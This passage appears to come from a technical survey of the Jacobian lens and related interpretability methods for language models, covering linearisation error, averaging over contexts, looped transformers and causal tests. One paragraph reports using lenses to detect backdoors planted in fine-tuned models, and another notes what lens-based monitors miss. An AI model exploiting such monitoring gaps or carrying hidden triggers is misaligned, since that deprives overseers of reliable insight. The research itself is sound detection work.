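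### Step-like responses

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 inputs that were partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture,

$$(1 - \alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for two countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A.

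In the early layers, the state moved roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near one end until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. This transition sharpened mostly between about 21% and 42% of depth. The component along the two countries' J-lens vectors switched over a narrower range of $\alpha$ than the rest of the state.

The researchers also looked at the value of $\alpha$ where each pair was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the individual states lay near the midpoint. By about halfway through the model, most of the J-lens components were close to one country or the other, though many of the remaining ones were still in between. So the model represented one country or the other, depending on the sentence, rather than just averaging the two.

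A derivative describes such a response badly. As an illustration, let the position along the line be

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(\alpha - 0.5)}}.$$

A linear forecast can greatly underestimate or overestimate a change, depending on where we take the derivative. At $\alpha = 1$, the slope is about 0.0009, so the forecast for replacing country A with country B, which lowers $\alpha$ by 1, is a fall of about 0.0009. The true fall is almost 1. At the threshold, $\alpha = 0.5$, the slope is 5, so the forecast for raising $\alpha$ to 1 is a rise of 2.5, five times the true rise.

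The experiment mainly concerns linear maps that begin in the early layers. The switch became no sharper after about 38% of depth, so there is no evidence that later layers add another such threshold. The experiment doesn't rule one out, though, because most states are already close to one country or the other by that depth, and the researchers didn't mix two states directly in the later layers.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the model's output. The researchers took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, moved gradually from one to the other, and measured how the output changed. They found stable regions where small changes to the state barely affect the output. Dissimilar prompts fall in different regions and produce different next-token predictions. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the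 boundaries sharpen with more training and in larger models.

As the state moved from one prompt's value to another's, it typically crossed a single boundary between regions, even though hundreds or thousands of the MLP's gates changed sign. The number of nonlinear parts that change therefore greatly overstates how much the output changes. Within a region, the whole model is less sensitive to changes in the state than the stacked layers in the example above, and a linear forecast of "almost no change" is right. The forecast fails when the change is large enough to cross a boundary, as replacing one country with another is meant to be.

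### Higher-order expansions

Keeping more terms of the Taylor series reduces the error for some layers but not others. The second-order term removes the whole error for the layer $x + x^2/10$. It does not help with $x + \max(0, x-1)$ expanded at $x = 0.5$, because every derivative after the first is zero there, so even adding all the higher terms would miss the change in slope at $x = 1$. The second-order term also requires second derivatives, and a model with 1,600 entries in its hidden state has about 4 billion of them at each layer.

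A Taylor approximation can also fail when the function is smooth. The Taylor series of the curve $s(\alpha)$ around $\alpha = 1$ converges only for steps shorter than about 0.52. Replacing country A with country B is a step of 1, so adding more terms eventually makes the forecast worse.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues) uses higher-order terms for a different purpose. A jet of order $k$ is the Taylor polynomial of a function up to its $k$th term. The paper shows that the logit lens is the order-zero case, obtained by expanding the final normalisation and unembedding around a middle layer's state and keeping only the constant. Higher orders correct this constant using the difference between the middle state and the true final state, so they require the final state, which the Jacobian lens is meant to work without.

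The method can also separate the contributions of different paths through the network. A network of $L$ linear layers, each adding its output to the state, is a sum over $2^L$ paths, because each path either passes through or skips each layer. For nonlinear layers, Chen and colleagues split a layer's input into the contributions of earlier layers and expand the layer's function around each contribution separately. They combine the results with weights that add up to one.

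The remaining error need not disappear as $k$ grows, because a single contribution can be far from the full sum, however many terms the expansion has. The paper therefore presents jets as a way to rewrite a network's computation, with the remainder included, rather than to approximate it. In the experiments, the expansion's token scores could still be close to the original model's, with a cosine similarity near 1. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, the version published in 2026, likewise divides the model into explicit paths and remainders.

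Jets help identify which paths produce an output, and the remainder measures how much of that output the paths leave unexplained. The Jacobian lens does not calculate a remainder, so readers cannot tell from its readout whether the linear map is accurate.

### Measured errors at different depths

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) treats the layers as successive moments in time and analyses each layer's full Jacobian. This analysis can show which directions a layer stretches or shrinks, but it doesn't by itself show how large a change in the layer's input can be before the linear approximation fails.

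*Flash-Jacobian* (2026), a Zenodo preprint, groups similar tokens into clusters and uses a single Jacobian to summarise what a layer does to each cluster. In the three small models it covers, Qwen-3.5-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, the fidelity of these summaries was highest in the middle layers and collapsed in the late ones. The preprint attributes the collapse to the behaviour of the MLP's gates, not to tokens lying far from the centre of their cluster.

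If this is right, it undermines the assumption that late layers are easy to approximate. But the preprint has not gone through peer review, and its author has attached a notice saying that this version contains inaccuracies that are being corrected. It also measures the error of one layer at a time, whereas the Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers at once. To first order, the total error is

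$$\text{error} \approx \sum_{k \ge \ell} G_k\, \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the new error that layer $k$ introduces and $G_k$ is the Jacobian of the layers after it, which enlarges or shrinks that error. Closer to the output, this sum has fewer terms, but if *Flash-Jacobian* is right, each term may be larger. The total could go either way. Only at the last layer are the two kinds of error the same.

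The available figures for replacing all the remaining layers come from averaged matrices. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses' readouts with Claude Sonnet 4.5's actual next-token probabilities. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens matched those probabilities less closely than the tuned lens and even the logit lens did. The researchers regard this as an advantage for finding intermediate concepts, but it is a clear failure of numerical faithfulness.

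Wang and Reid found something similar in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. When they used the averaged matrix to replace 39 layers at once, the top word matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet for the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the top word was "Italy", the country the prompt describes but never names, even though the mapped state had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the final state. This single example shows that a concept can remain readable despite a poor approximation, but not how often that happens.

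### Where the linear map fails in looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times instead of once, so researchers can compare linear maps within one repetition with maps that cross from one repetition to the next. Wang and Reid adapted the Jacobian lens to two such models by treating each use of a layer as a separate layer.

Ouro, the model with the large change in its last layer, runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. It is trained to make the state at the end of every loop readable through the unembedding. A lens targeting Ouro's final state showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When Wang and Reid used a separate lens for the end of each loop, "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained in the later ones. The concept was therefore in the hidden state by the second loop, but the linear map to the final output lost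 it.

The riddle allowed them to test this more closely, because they could check that "Italy" was present at both ends of a map.

| Linear map | Layers replaced | Cosine similarity to the true state | Does "Italy" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle to end | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

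The map between Ouro's loops reproduced the overall state better than the map in Qwen did, but it reduced the component for "Italy" to about a tenth of its true value, leaving it no stronger than the components for unrelated concepts. Overall similarity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular word will appear in a readout.

Wang and Reid propose that Ouro turns its conclusions into something close to output tokens at the end of each loop, and that the next loop converts them nonlinearly back into its own internal format. If so, the number of layers a linear map replaces matters less than whether it crosses a loop boundary. The comparison doesn't fully separate these two effects, because many of the maps that cross a boundary also span more layers.

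The other model, Huginn, repeats a core of four layers, with two layers before it and two after. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times. Each lens worked only over the last one or two repetitions before its target state. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was present throughout, but no single lens could show this. A lens aimed at repetition 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, one aimed at repetition 8 ranked it first at repetition 7, and one aimed at repetition 12 ranked it first at repetitions 10 and 11.

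A further experiment suggests why. At every repetition, Huginn receives the output of its first two layers again as input. Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth repetition onwards. The median rank of the correct answer in the readouts fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they instead substituted the input from a different prompt, the model gave that prompt's answer in all 30 variants they tried, even when they did so only for the last few repetitions.

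Huginn therefore seems to recompute "Tokyo" from the input each time and hardly uses the copy from several repetitions earlier. The derivative of a late state with respect to that earlier copy is therefore small, so a lens built from such derivatives omits "Tokyo" even though the earlier state contains it. This is the same failure of content faithfulness as in the two-number model after the lookup.

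Ordinary transformers don't receive their input again in this way, so the distance at which Huginn's lenses fail doesn't apply to them. Wang and Reid computed these maps as averages over 1,000 prompts, so nonlinearity within a single text isn't the only cause of the failures. They attribute much of the general loss of accuracy over long distances to this averaging, because Jacobians from different prompts point in different directions and cancel.

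## What averaging over contexts keeps and what it cancels

Some of the cancellation between Jacobians from different prompts is deliberate. Gurnee and colleagues average them because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the word is used in that text.

### Why the lens averages

Suppose that slightly strengthening "France" in a hidden state makes the model a little more likely to say "France" in any text, and also much more likely to say "French" in a text about someone's mother tongue. Say the effect on "France" is 0.5 in each of ten texts, while the effect on "French" is 2 in the mother-tongue text and 0 in the other nine. "French" ranks first in the Jacobian from the mother-tongue text, by 2 to 0.5, but "France" ranks first in the average over all ten, by 0.5 to 0.2. The average predicts the effect in the mother-tongue text less accurately,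 but it better identifies what the state represents.

This may also be why ten prompts were enough for a usable lens. Ten prompts of 128 tokens contain 1,280 source positions and 82,560 pairs of source and target positions, so the average already covers many uses of each direction, although positions in the same text are not independent.

### When opposite effects cancel

Averaging removes a text's particular use of a concept whether or not that use matters. Suppose that in one context, a small increase along a direction $v$ raises a token's score by the same amount, so the derivative is +1. In another, the text includes an instruction to reverse every answer, and the derivative is −1. Removing one unit of $v$ changes the score by 1 in both contexts, but the average derivative is 0. This can happen even when the linear map within each context is perfectly accurate.

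If all the effects of $v$ cancel in this way, then $Jv = 0$. The inner product of $v$ with the J-lens vector of a token is $u^\top \Gamma J v$, where $u$ is the token's unembedding row and $\Gamma$ the gain, so it is 0 for every token. No readout can show $v$, and ablating J-lens vectors removes none of it, which would leave the model's use of $v$ intact.

If the split is uneven, with a derivative of +1 in 80% of contexts and −1 in the other 20%, the average is 0.6. The direction now appears in readouts, but the lens predicts the wrong sign for its effect in that 20% of contexts. Taking the median would give +1, which is still wrong in those contexts.

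### Three factors that set a direction's strength

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a general formula for what survives the average. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian from a hidden state in context $c$ to the final state $\tau$ positions later. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of $v$ in the lens is the length of $Jv$, and

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

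The factors are:

- Response size, $a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v \rVert$, is the average length of the response to a small change along $v$, ignoring its direction.
- Consistency across later positions is $\rho_\tau(v) = \mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v \rVert \,/\, a(v)$. It is 1 if the response points the same way at every later position.
- Consistency across contexts is $\rho_c(v) = \lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v \rVert \,/\, \mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v \rVert$. It is 1 if the response, once averaged over positions, points the same way in every context.

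Both ratios lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. A ratio counts as 0 when its denominator is 0. The table covers four directions, with two contexts, two later positions and single-number responses.

| Responses in context A | Responses in context B | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
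| 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 1, −3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The direction in the second row has twice the effect of the direction in the first, but the lens cannot detect it. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that a document's topic has a steady effect across positions, while the effect of the current word's type changes quickly. For inconsistency across contexts, they give the example of a text containing the statement "today is opposite day".

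The formula is an identity, because multiplying the three factors cancels the denominators and leaves $\lVert Jv \rVert$. It holds for any network, so we need measurements to learn which concepts in a real model have consistent effects.

The researchers also consider Jacobians that are the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to each. They assume the specific parts are, on average, no larger than the shared part. If $\eta$ is the typical overlap between the specific responses of two random contexts, relative to their size, then averaging shrinks the specific part to at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times the size of the shared part. For example, if the overlap is 0.01, the averaged specific part is at most 10% of the size of the shared part.

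Ostrow and colleagues start their average at the next position, whereas the Jacobian lens includes the current one. The formula works either way, but the choice matters near the output. At the final state, a change at one position has no effect on later positions, so all of those Jacobians are zero. The Jacobian at the current position is the identity in every context, so averaging cancels nothing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that pairs with the same source and target position were especially prominent in later layers. Cancellation should therefore be a smaller problem in those layers than in the middle of the network.

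### An average unlike any of its parts

An average matrix can have properties that none of the original matrices has. For example,

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left stretches one direction three times as much as the other. Their average stretches all directions equally, so the difference between directions disappears.

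Ostrow and colleagues looked for this effect in four open models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B. Using 96 prompts from 16 datasets, including news, poems, recipes and program code, they computed 768 Jacobians per model, each from the middle layer to the final state one token later. They then compared the 100 largest singular values of each matrix, which measure how much it stretches the directions it amplifies most. On a two-dimensional plot of these values, the average Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones.

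The plot shows that we can't treat the average as a typical example of how the model responds. It doesn't show that the readouts are wrong, because the average is supposed to remove what is peculiar to each text, so some difference is intended. The comparison starts halfway through each model and leaves out the current position, so it may not apply to late layers.

A direction's strength in the lens is also unrelated to how much the hidden states vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example of two directions. The first has the same effect everywhere, while the effect of the second changes sign between contexts and between positions, so averaging cancels it. The lens therefore selects the first direction whether it accounts for 1% of the variance or 99%, where the second accounts for the rest.

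The theory is compatible with the finding that J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did. But it would be equally compatible with 90%, so the low figure doesn't confirm it. The lens could also still capture the important content while explaining little of the variance, because a model can depend heavily on a direction along which its states hardly vary.

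### Tests on a Bayes filter and small transformers

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues made an artificial language in which they could set each factor separately. In this language, three hidden counters move around rings of two or eight positions. At each step, a counter usually moves by a fixed amount, sometimes with a little random drift, but occasionally it jumps to a random position. About one token in five shows where the counters are, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, a model has to remember the last positions shown and update them at each step.

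A Bayes filter is the optimal predictor for such a process, and the researchers could derive its lens by hand. They also trained two-layer transformers, with 128 numbers in each hidden state, until the transformers predicted as well as the filter. They then checked whether the lens ranked the three counters in the order the theory predicts.

| Factor | What differed between the counters | Predicted value of the factor | Ranking in the transformers |
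|---|---|---|---|
| Response size | Chance of moving on instead of jumping: 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Consistency across positions | Places moved per token on a ring of eight: 4, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.35, 1 | As predicted, except in one run at one layer |
| Consistency across contexts | How often the token shows the opposite place: 50%, 12.5%, never | 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, but with noisier results |

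In the last experiment, a signal in the preceding token indicates whether the place shown is reversed. A counter that is reversed half the time is an instance of the +1 and −1 example, and the filter's lens gives it a strength of zero. In the transformers, however, its consistency across contexts was far above zero, while the consistent counters scored lower than predicted. Several of the lens's directions matched the reversal signal, or whether the token was blank, rather than any counter.

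The researchers suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context. If so, complete cancellation would be rarer in trained networks than the arithmetic suggests, because a direction would have the same effect in most contexts. One small experiment provides only weak evidence for this.

A stricter test used two counters, one still and one moving. The theory predicts how persistent the still counter must be to overtake the moving one in the lens. The prediction was exact for the filter and off by up to about 0.07, on a persistence scale of 0 to 1, across 220 trained transformers.

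These results support the theory where its assumptions are easiest to satisfy. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models, on a task that was easy to learn. A two-layer model also can't show how the three factors change over the dozens of layers in a large model.

### Derivatives compared with regression

The review that Anthropic invited argues for derivatives over regression because a very small change should not trigger further inference in later layers. Averaging over many texts makes this argument stronger. Let $b$ be the amount of "basketball" in a state, and suppose later layers add $\max(0, b-1)$ of "Chicago". In 90% of texts, $b$ is 0 and the derivative is 0. In the other 10%, $b$ is 2 and the derivative is 1. The average derivative is 0.1, while the regression line through $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ has a slope of 0.5. For a state with $b = 2$, regression correctly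 predicts 1 unit of "Chicago" in the final state. The average derivative predicts only 0.2, because the computation is inactive in the 90% of texts without basketball.

The average derivative still contains some inference, though, because in the texts about basketball the computation is already switched on.

A regression slope can also reflect information that comes from other positions. Suppose the final state copies a number from an earlier position, and the current state contains a number that usually resembles it. A regression on the current state alone might find a slope of 0.8. But changing the number in the current state doesn't affect the final state, so the derivative is 0.

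### Stein's lemma

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* nevertheless links the average Jacobian to regression, using a result in statistics called Stein's lemma. For a single number $x$ with probability density $p$, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = -\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

provided that $f(x)p(x)$ vanishes at infinity. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $p'(x)/p(x) = -(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the equation becomes

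$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(x), x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression line. In the basketball example, if $b$ followed a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope would both be about 0.159. For hidden states, the corresponding result is

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

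On this view, the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final states, averaged over the current and later positions. This would largely remove the contrast in the invited review. If a concept at one position determines what later layers compute from it, a regression and an average of derivatives would assign the concept the same effects.

Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian. Some of their coordinates have extreme outliers, and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does allow for this with an exact correction,

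$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\, r(h)^\top\big],$$

where $W^*$ is the regression matrix and $r(h)$ measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at $h$. The objection therefore leaves the formula intact, but it undermines the claim that the lens is close to the best linear prediction, because the correction may be large.

The derivation also treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a real text the final state depends on earlier positions too. A regression can then differ from the derivative even if everything is Gaussian, as the copied number in the example above shows. The Jacobian lens also leaves out the constant that the best linear prediction includes.

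The correction vanishes if $f$ is linear, whatever the distribution of the states. This helps to explain why *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, which presents its results as work in progress, found that both the correction and the error due to curvature shrank towards the output in Qwen3-8B. Close to the end of the network, a derivative and a regression therefore give similar linear approximations.

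### Changing what goes into the average

Some of the information that averaging cancels can be recovered. In the second row of the table of responses, the effect alternates between 2 and −2. If we multiply every second response by −1 before averaging, the strength becomes 2 instead of 0. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses based on this idea, each tuned to effects that change across positions at a particular rate. In their artificial language, each lens favoured the counter that moved at the matching speed, although they report this for only one training run.

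*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* instead discards most of the Jacobians. It counts the places in a Qwen3-8B readout where a known intermediate concept appears among the top ten words. Keeping only the largest 20% of Jacobians, ranked by squared size, raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the largest 1% lowered it to 16.5. The gain from keeping 20% varied across the six kinds of task, and questions that needed several steps of factual reasoning did not improve. Small Jacobians thus seem to add mostly noise, but selecting by size does not stop large Jacobians that point in opposite directions from cancelling.

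Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens addresses this cancellation more directly. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the method sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and adds the eight averages using weights that may be negative. If the +1 and −1 contexts fell into separate clusters, weights of 1 and −1 would give a total of 2, and the direction would appear in readouts. But the result is still one matrix for all contexts, so it would predict the wrong sign in the −1 contexts.

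The weights come from tasks with known intermediate concepts, so the J++-lens, unlike the Jacobian lens, requires labelled examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. When they decoded the difference in weights between a backdoored model and the original model, the J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 settings. The J++-lens also changes how the derivatives are computed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clustering helped.

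### The R-lens

A lens that changes the derivatives but not the model's own computation helps to separate the two causes. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a 2026 post by Blank and colleagues, keeps the same averaging but modifies the backward pass with three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The first two rules treat the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function as constants. The third halves the ordinary derivative for each of the two branches that a gated MLP multiplies together.

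Like Golden's frozen matrices, these rules trade accuracy about small changes for accuracy about the output. In an MLP without constant terms, multiplying the state by the modified Jacobian gives the MLP's actual update, whereas multiplying it by the ordinary Jacobian does not. Blank and colleagues explain the method as a way to stop errors from building up over many layers.

In the examples, the R-lens showed concepts at much earlier layers than the Jacobian lens did. At the word "sushi", in a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. Across five kinds of task, the R-lens found intermediate concepts more often in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. The advantage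 grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

Blank and colleagues also ablated the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 factual questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens directions. The ordinary derivative is the one that correctly predicts small changes, but an ablation is a large change.

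Both lenses average over contexts in the same way, so averaging alone can't explain the noise in the Jacobian lens's early readouts. It may still contribute, because the modified Jacobians might also be more consistent across texts and so cancel less when averaged. Either way, at least some early states contain concepts that the original lens misses. The post reports that the two lenses differ most in the early layers, so its results provide much less evidence about the late ones.

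## Tests of the readout against known internal content

Approximation error and cancellation could each make a readout wrong. Researchers can measure how often this happens by testing the readout on prompts for which they know in advance what the model has to work out before it answers.

### Recovering intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six families of such prompts: two-step factual questions, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept, always a single-token word, that appears neither in the text nor as the model's next token, like "spider" in the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs. For each prompt, the researchers chose one position and applied the lens there at every layer. They defined pass@$k$ as the share of concepts that ranked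 among the lens's top $k$ words in at least one layer.

To get one score per lens, they plotted pass@k against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, a concept whose best rank is $r$ contributes about

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}.$$

With $K = 100$, for example, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 10 contributes 0.5 and a rank of 100 contributes 0.

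The Jacobian lens scored highest in all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry because it is trained to predict the next token, which in those families is just a full stop or a line break.

The lenses gave different readouts on a two-step prompt where the model reached the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared lower in its list, if at all.

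These scores only partly measure content faithfulness. They count the concepts a lens finds and ignore any wrong words listed beside them. A concept counts even if it appears at only one layer, so we can't tell from a high score which layers to trust.

Accepting a match at any layer may also inflate the logit lens's score. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes this point in his invited review, which Anthropic published in the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He expects intermediate concepts often to remain in the state until late layers, where the logit lens works better and can find concepts it missed earlier. He also notes that a Jacobian lens built only from effects on the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the Jacobian lens's measured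 advantage therefore comes from including effects on later positions, not from correcting the drift in coordinates alone.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3, a large model, on problems that required combining two facts by addition, with ten filler dots in the prompt. Among the problems the model answered correctly, both hidden addends were in the logit lens's top ten number tokens 63% of the time. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both read out the sum best at layer 59, the last layer before the output.

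### False alarms and omissions

The experiments in which Claude copies a sentence while thinking about something else check for false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues recorded whether the target concept ranked first in the readout at any layer or position. This almost never happened when Claude wasn't told to think about the concept. When Claude was told to, it happened in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. The rate was in between when Claude was told to ignore the concept. So the lens does not list these words at random, although the test doesn't check the other words in the readout.

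A readout is less likely to match a sequence of known concepts by luck than a single one. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 ranked first in the readout at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 followed roughly 8% later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The lens misses some information that the model uses. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. When asked for the word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model may be able to choose a word that fits without representing the grammatical category in a form it can name. Either way, a monitor reading only the readouts from the prediction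 task would not learn that the model had identified the category.

Even when a word appears in the readout, it may not mean what it seems to. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) examined readouts for words that express hedging or a verdict on a claim. Hedging words appeared when the prompt described a false belief in the first person, but they appeared just as strongly when the same sentence template contained a true belief. The template's wording had therefore produced them, rather than inner uncertainty about the false belief.

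In the same study, the lens showed verdicts that the model was about to write, though it seemed to have formed and then suppressed them. When the researchers let the model continue for 12 more tokens, it wrote the verdict in 17 of 20 cases. Testing content faithfulness therefore requires both prompts that contain the supposed content and matched prompts that don't.

### Changing the concept and watching the answer

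A lens can show the right concept without identifying the direction that the model uses to compute its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Jacobian-lens readouts as descriptions, not as evidence of causal use. Ablations and swaps test causal use more directly.

Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured the change in the model's output probabilities as a KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

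They then swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind in 50 two-step questions. A swap succeeded if the model ranked the answer that fit the new concept first. With J-lens vectors, swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

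Swaps can also change a model's plan. Sonnet 4.5 completed a rhyming couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" before the model had written the end of the line, it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

Swaps might also succeed because the vector for "France" overlaps with the one for "Paris", so that swapping the country inserts part of the new answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the country, took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. If the country swap worked only by inserting the answer, both should have taken effect at the same depth.

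A failed swap is also hard to interpret. In *MicroLens* (2026), swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" failed at every layer, because "comfortable" entered the top of the readout only after later positions had received the information.

These tests look at one expected answer at a time. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also tested whether J-lens vectors predict the effects on other words. To first order, adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the vector $v_s$ for one word changes the score of another word $t$ by

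$$\Delta_t \approx \varepsilon\, v_t^\top v_s.$$

The researchers added such vectors to the hidden states of 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, at 53% of each model's depth. They ranked the other words by predicted effect and by measured effect, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they shuffled the words, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.04.

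In 18 of the 19 models, adding a word's vector also made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of words at the same depth and 98.7% at 73% of the model's depth. These results are good evidence that the readout is causally faithful across many models. However, a rank correlation does not test the predicted size of an effect, and adding a vector does not show that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

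### Splitting concept vectors

A concept may also have directions that the lens does not find. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Claude's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They approximated each resulting vector with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of its variance.

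To compare the two parts, researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they swapped the item for another from the same category that had not been among the ten most likely outputs. They counted the swap as a success if the new item became one of the five most likely outputs.

A second experiment used 90 two-step questions. The vector for each question's intermediate concept came from other prompts that implied the same concept through different clues. This experiment used 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15% of the variance. A trial counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept ranked first.

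| Directions swapped | Naming an item: in top five | Two-step question: ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part expressible in J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the state's components along the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values. The success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%. Much of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers using it to write the new concept into J-lens directions.

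In the first experiment, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, since $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$, while the remainder has about 97%. Scaling them to equal length enlarges the smaller part nearly fourfold relative to the larger one. The 59% and 5% figures are therefore for changes of equal size, not for the influence each part has in an unmodified state.

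The first experiment is also partly circular. By construction, J-lens vectors point in directions that make the model more likely to say a word, so they have an advantage when the task is to say that word. The second experiment is better evidence, because the model uses the intermediate concept without saying it.

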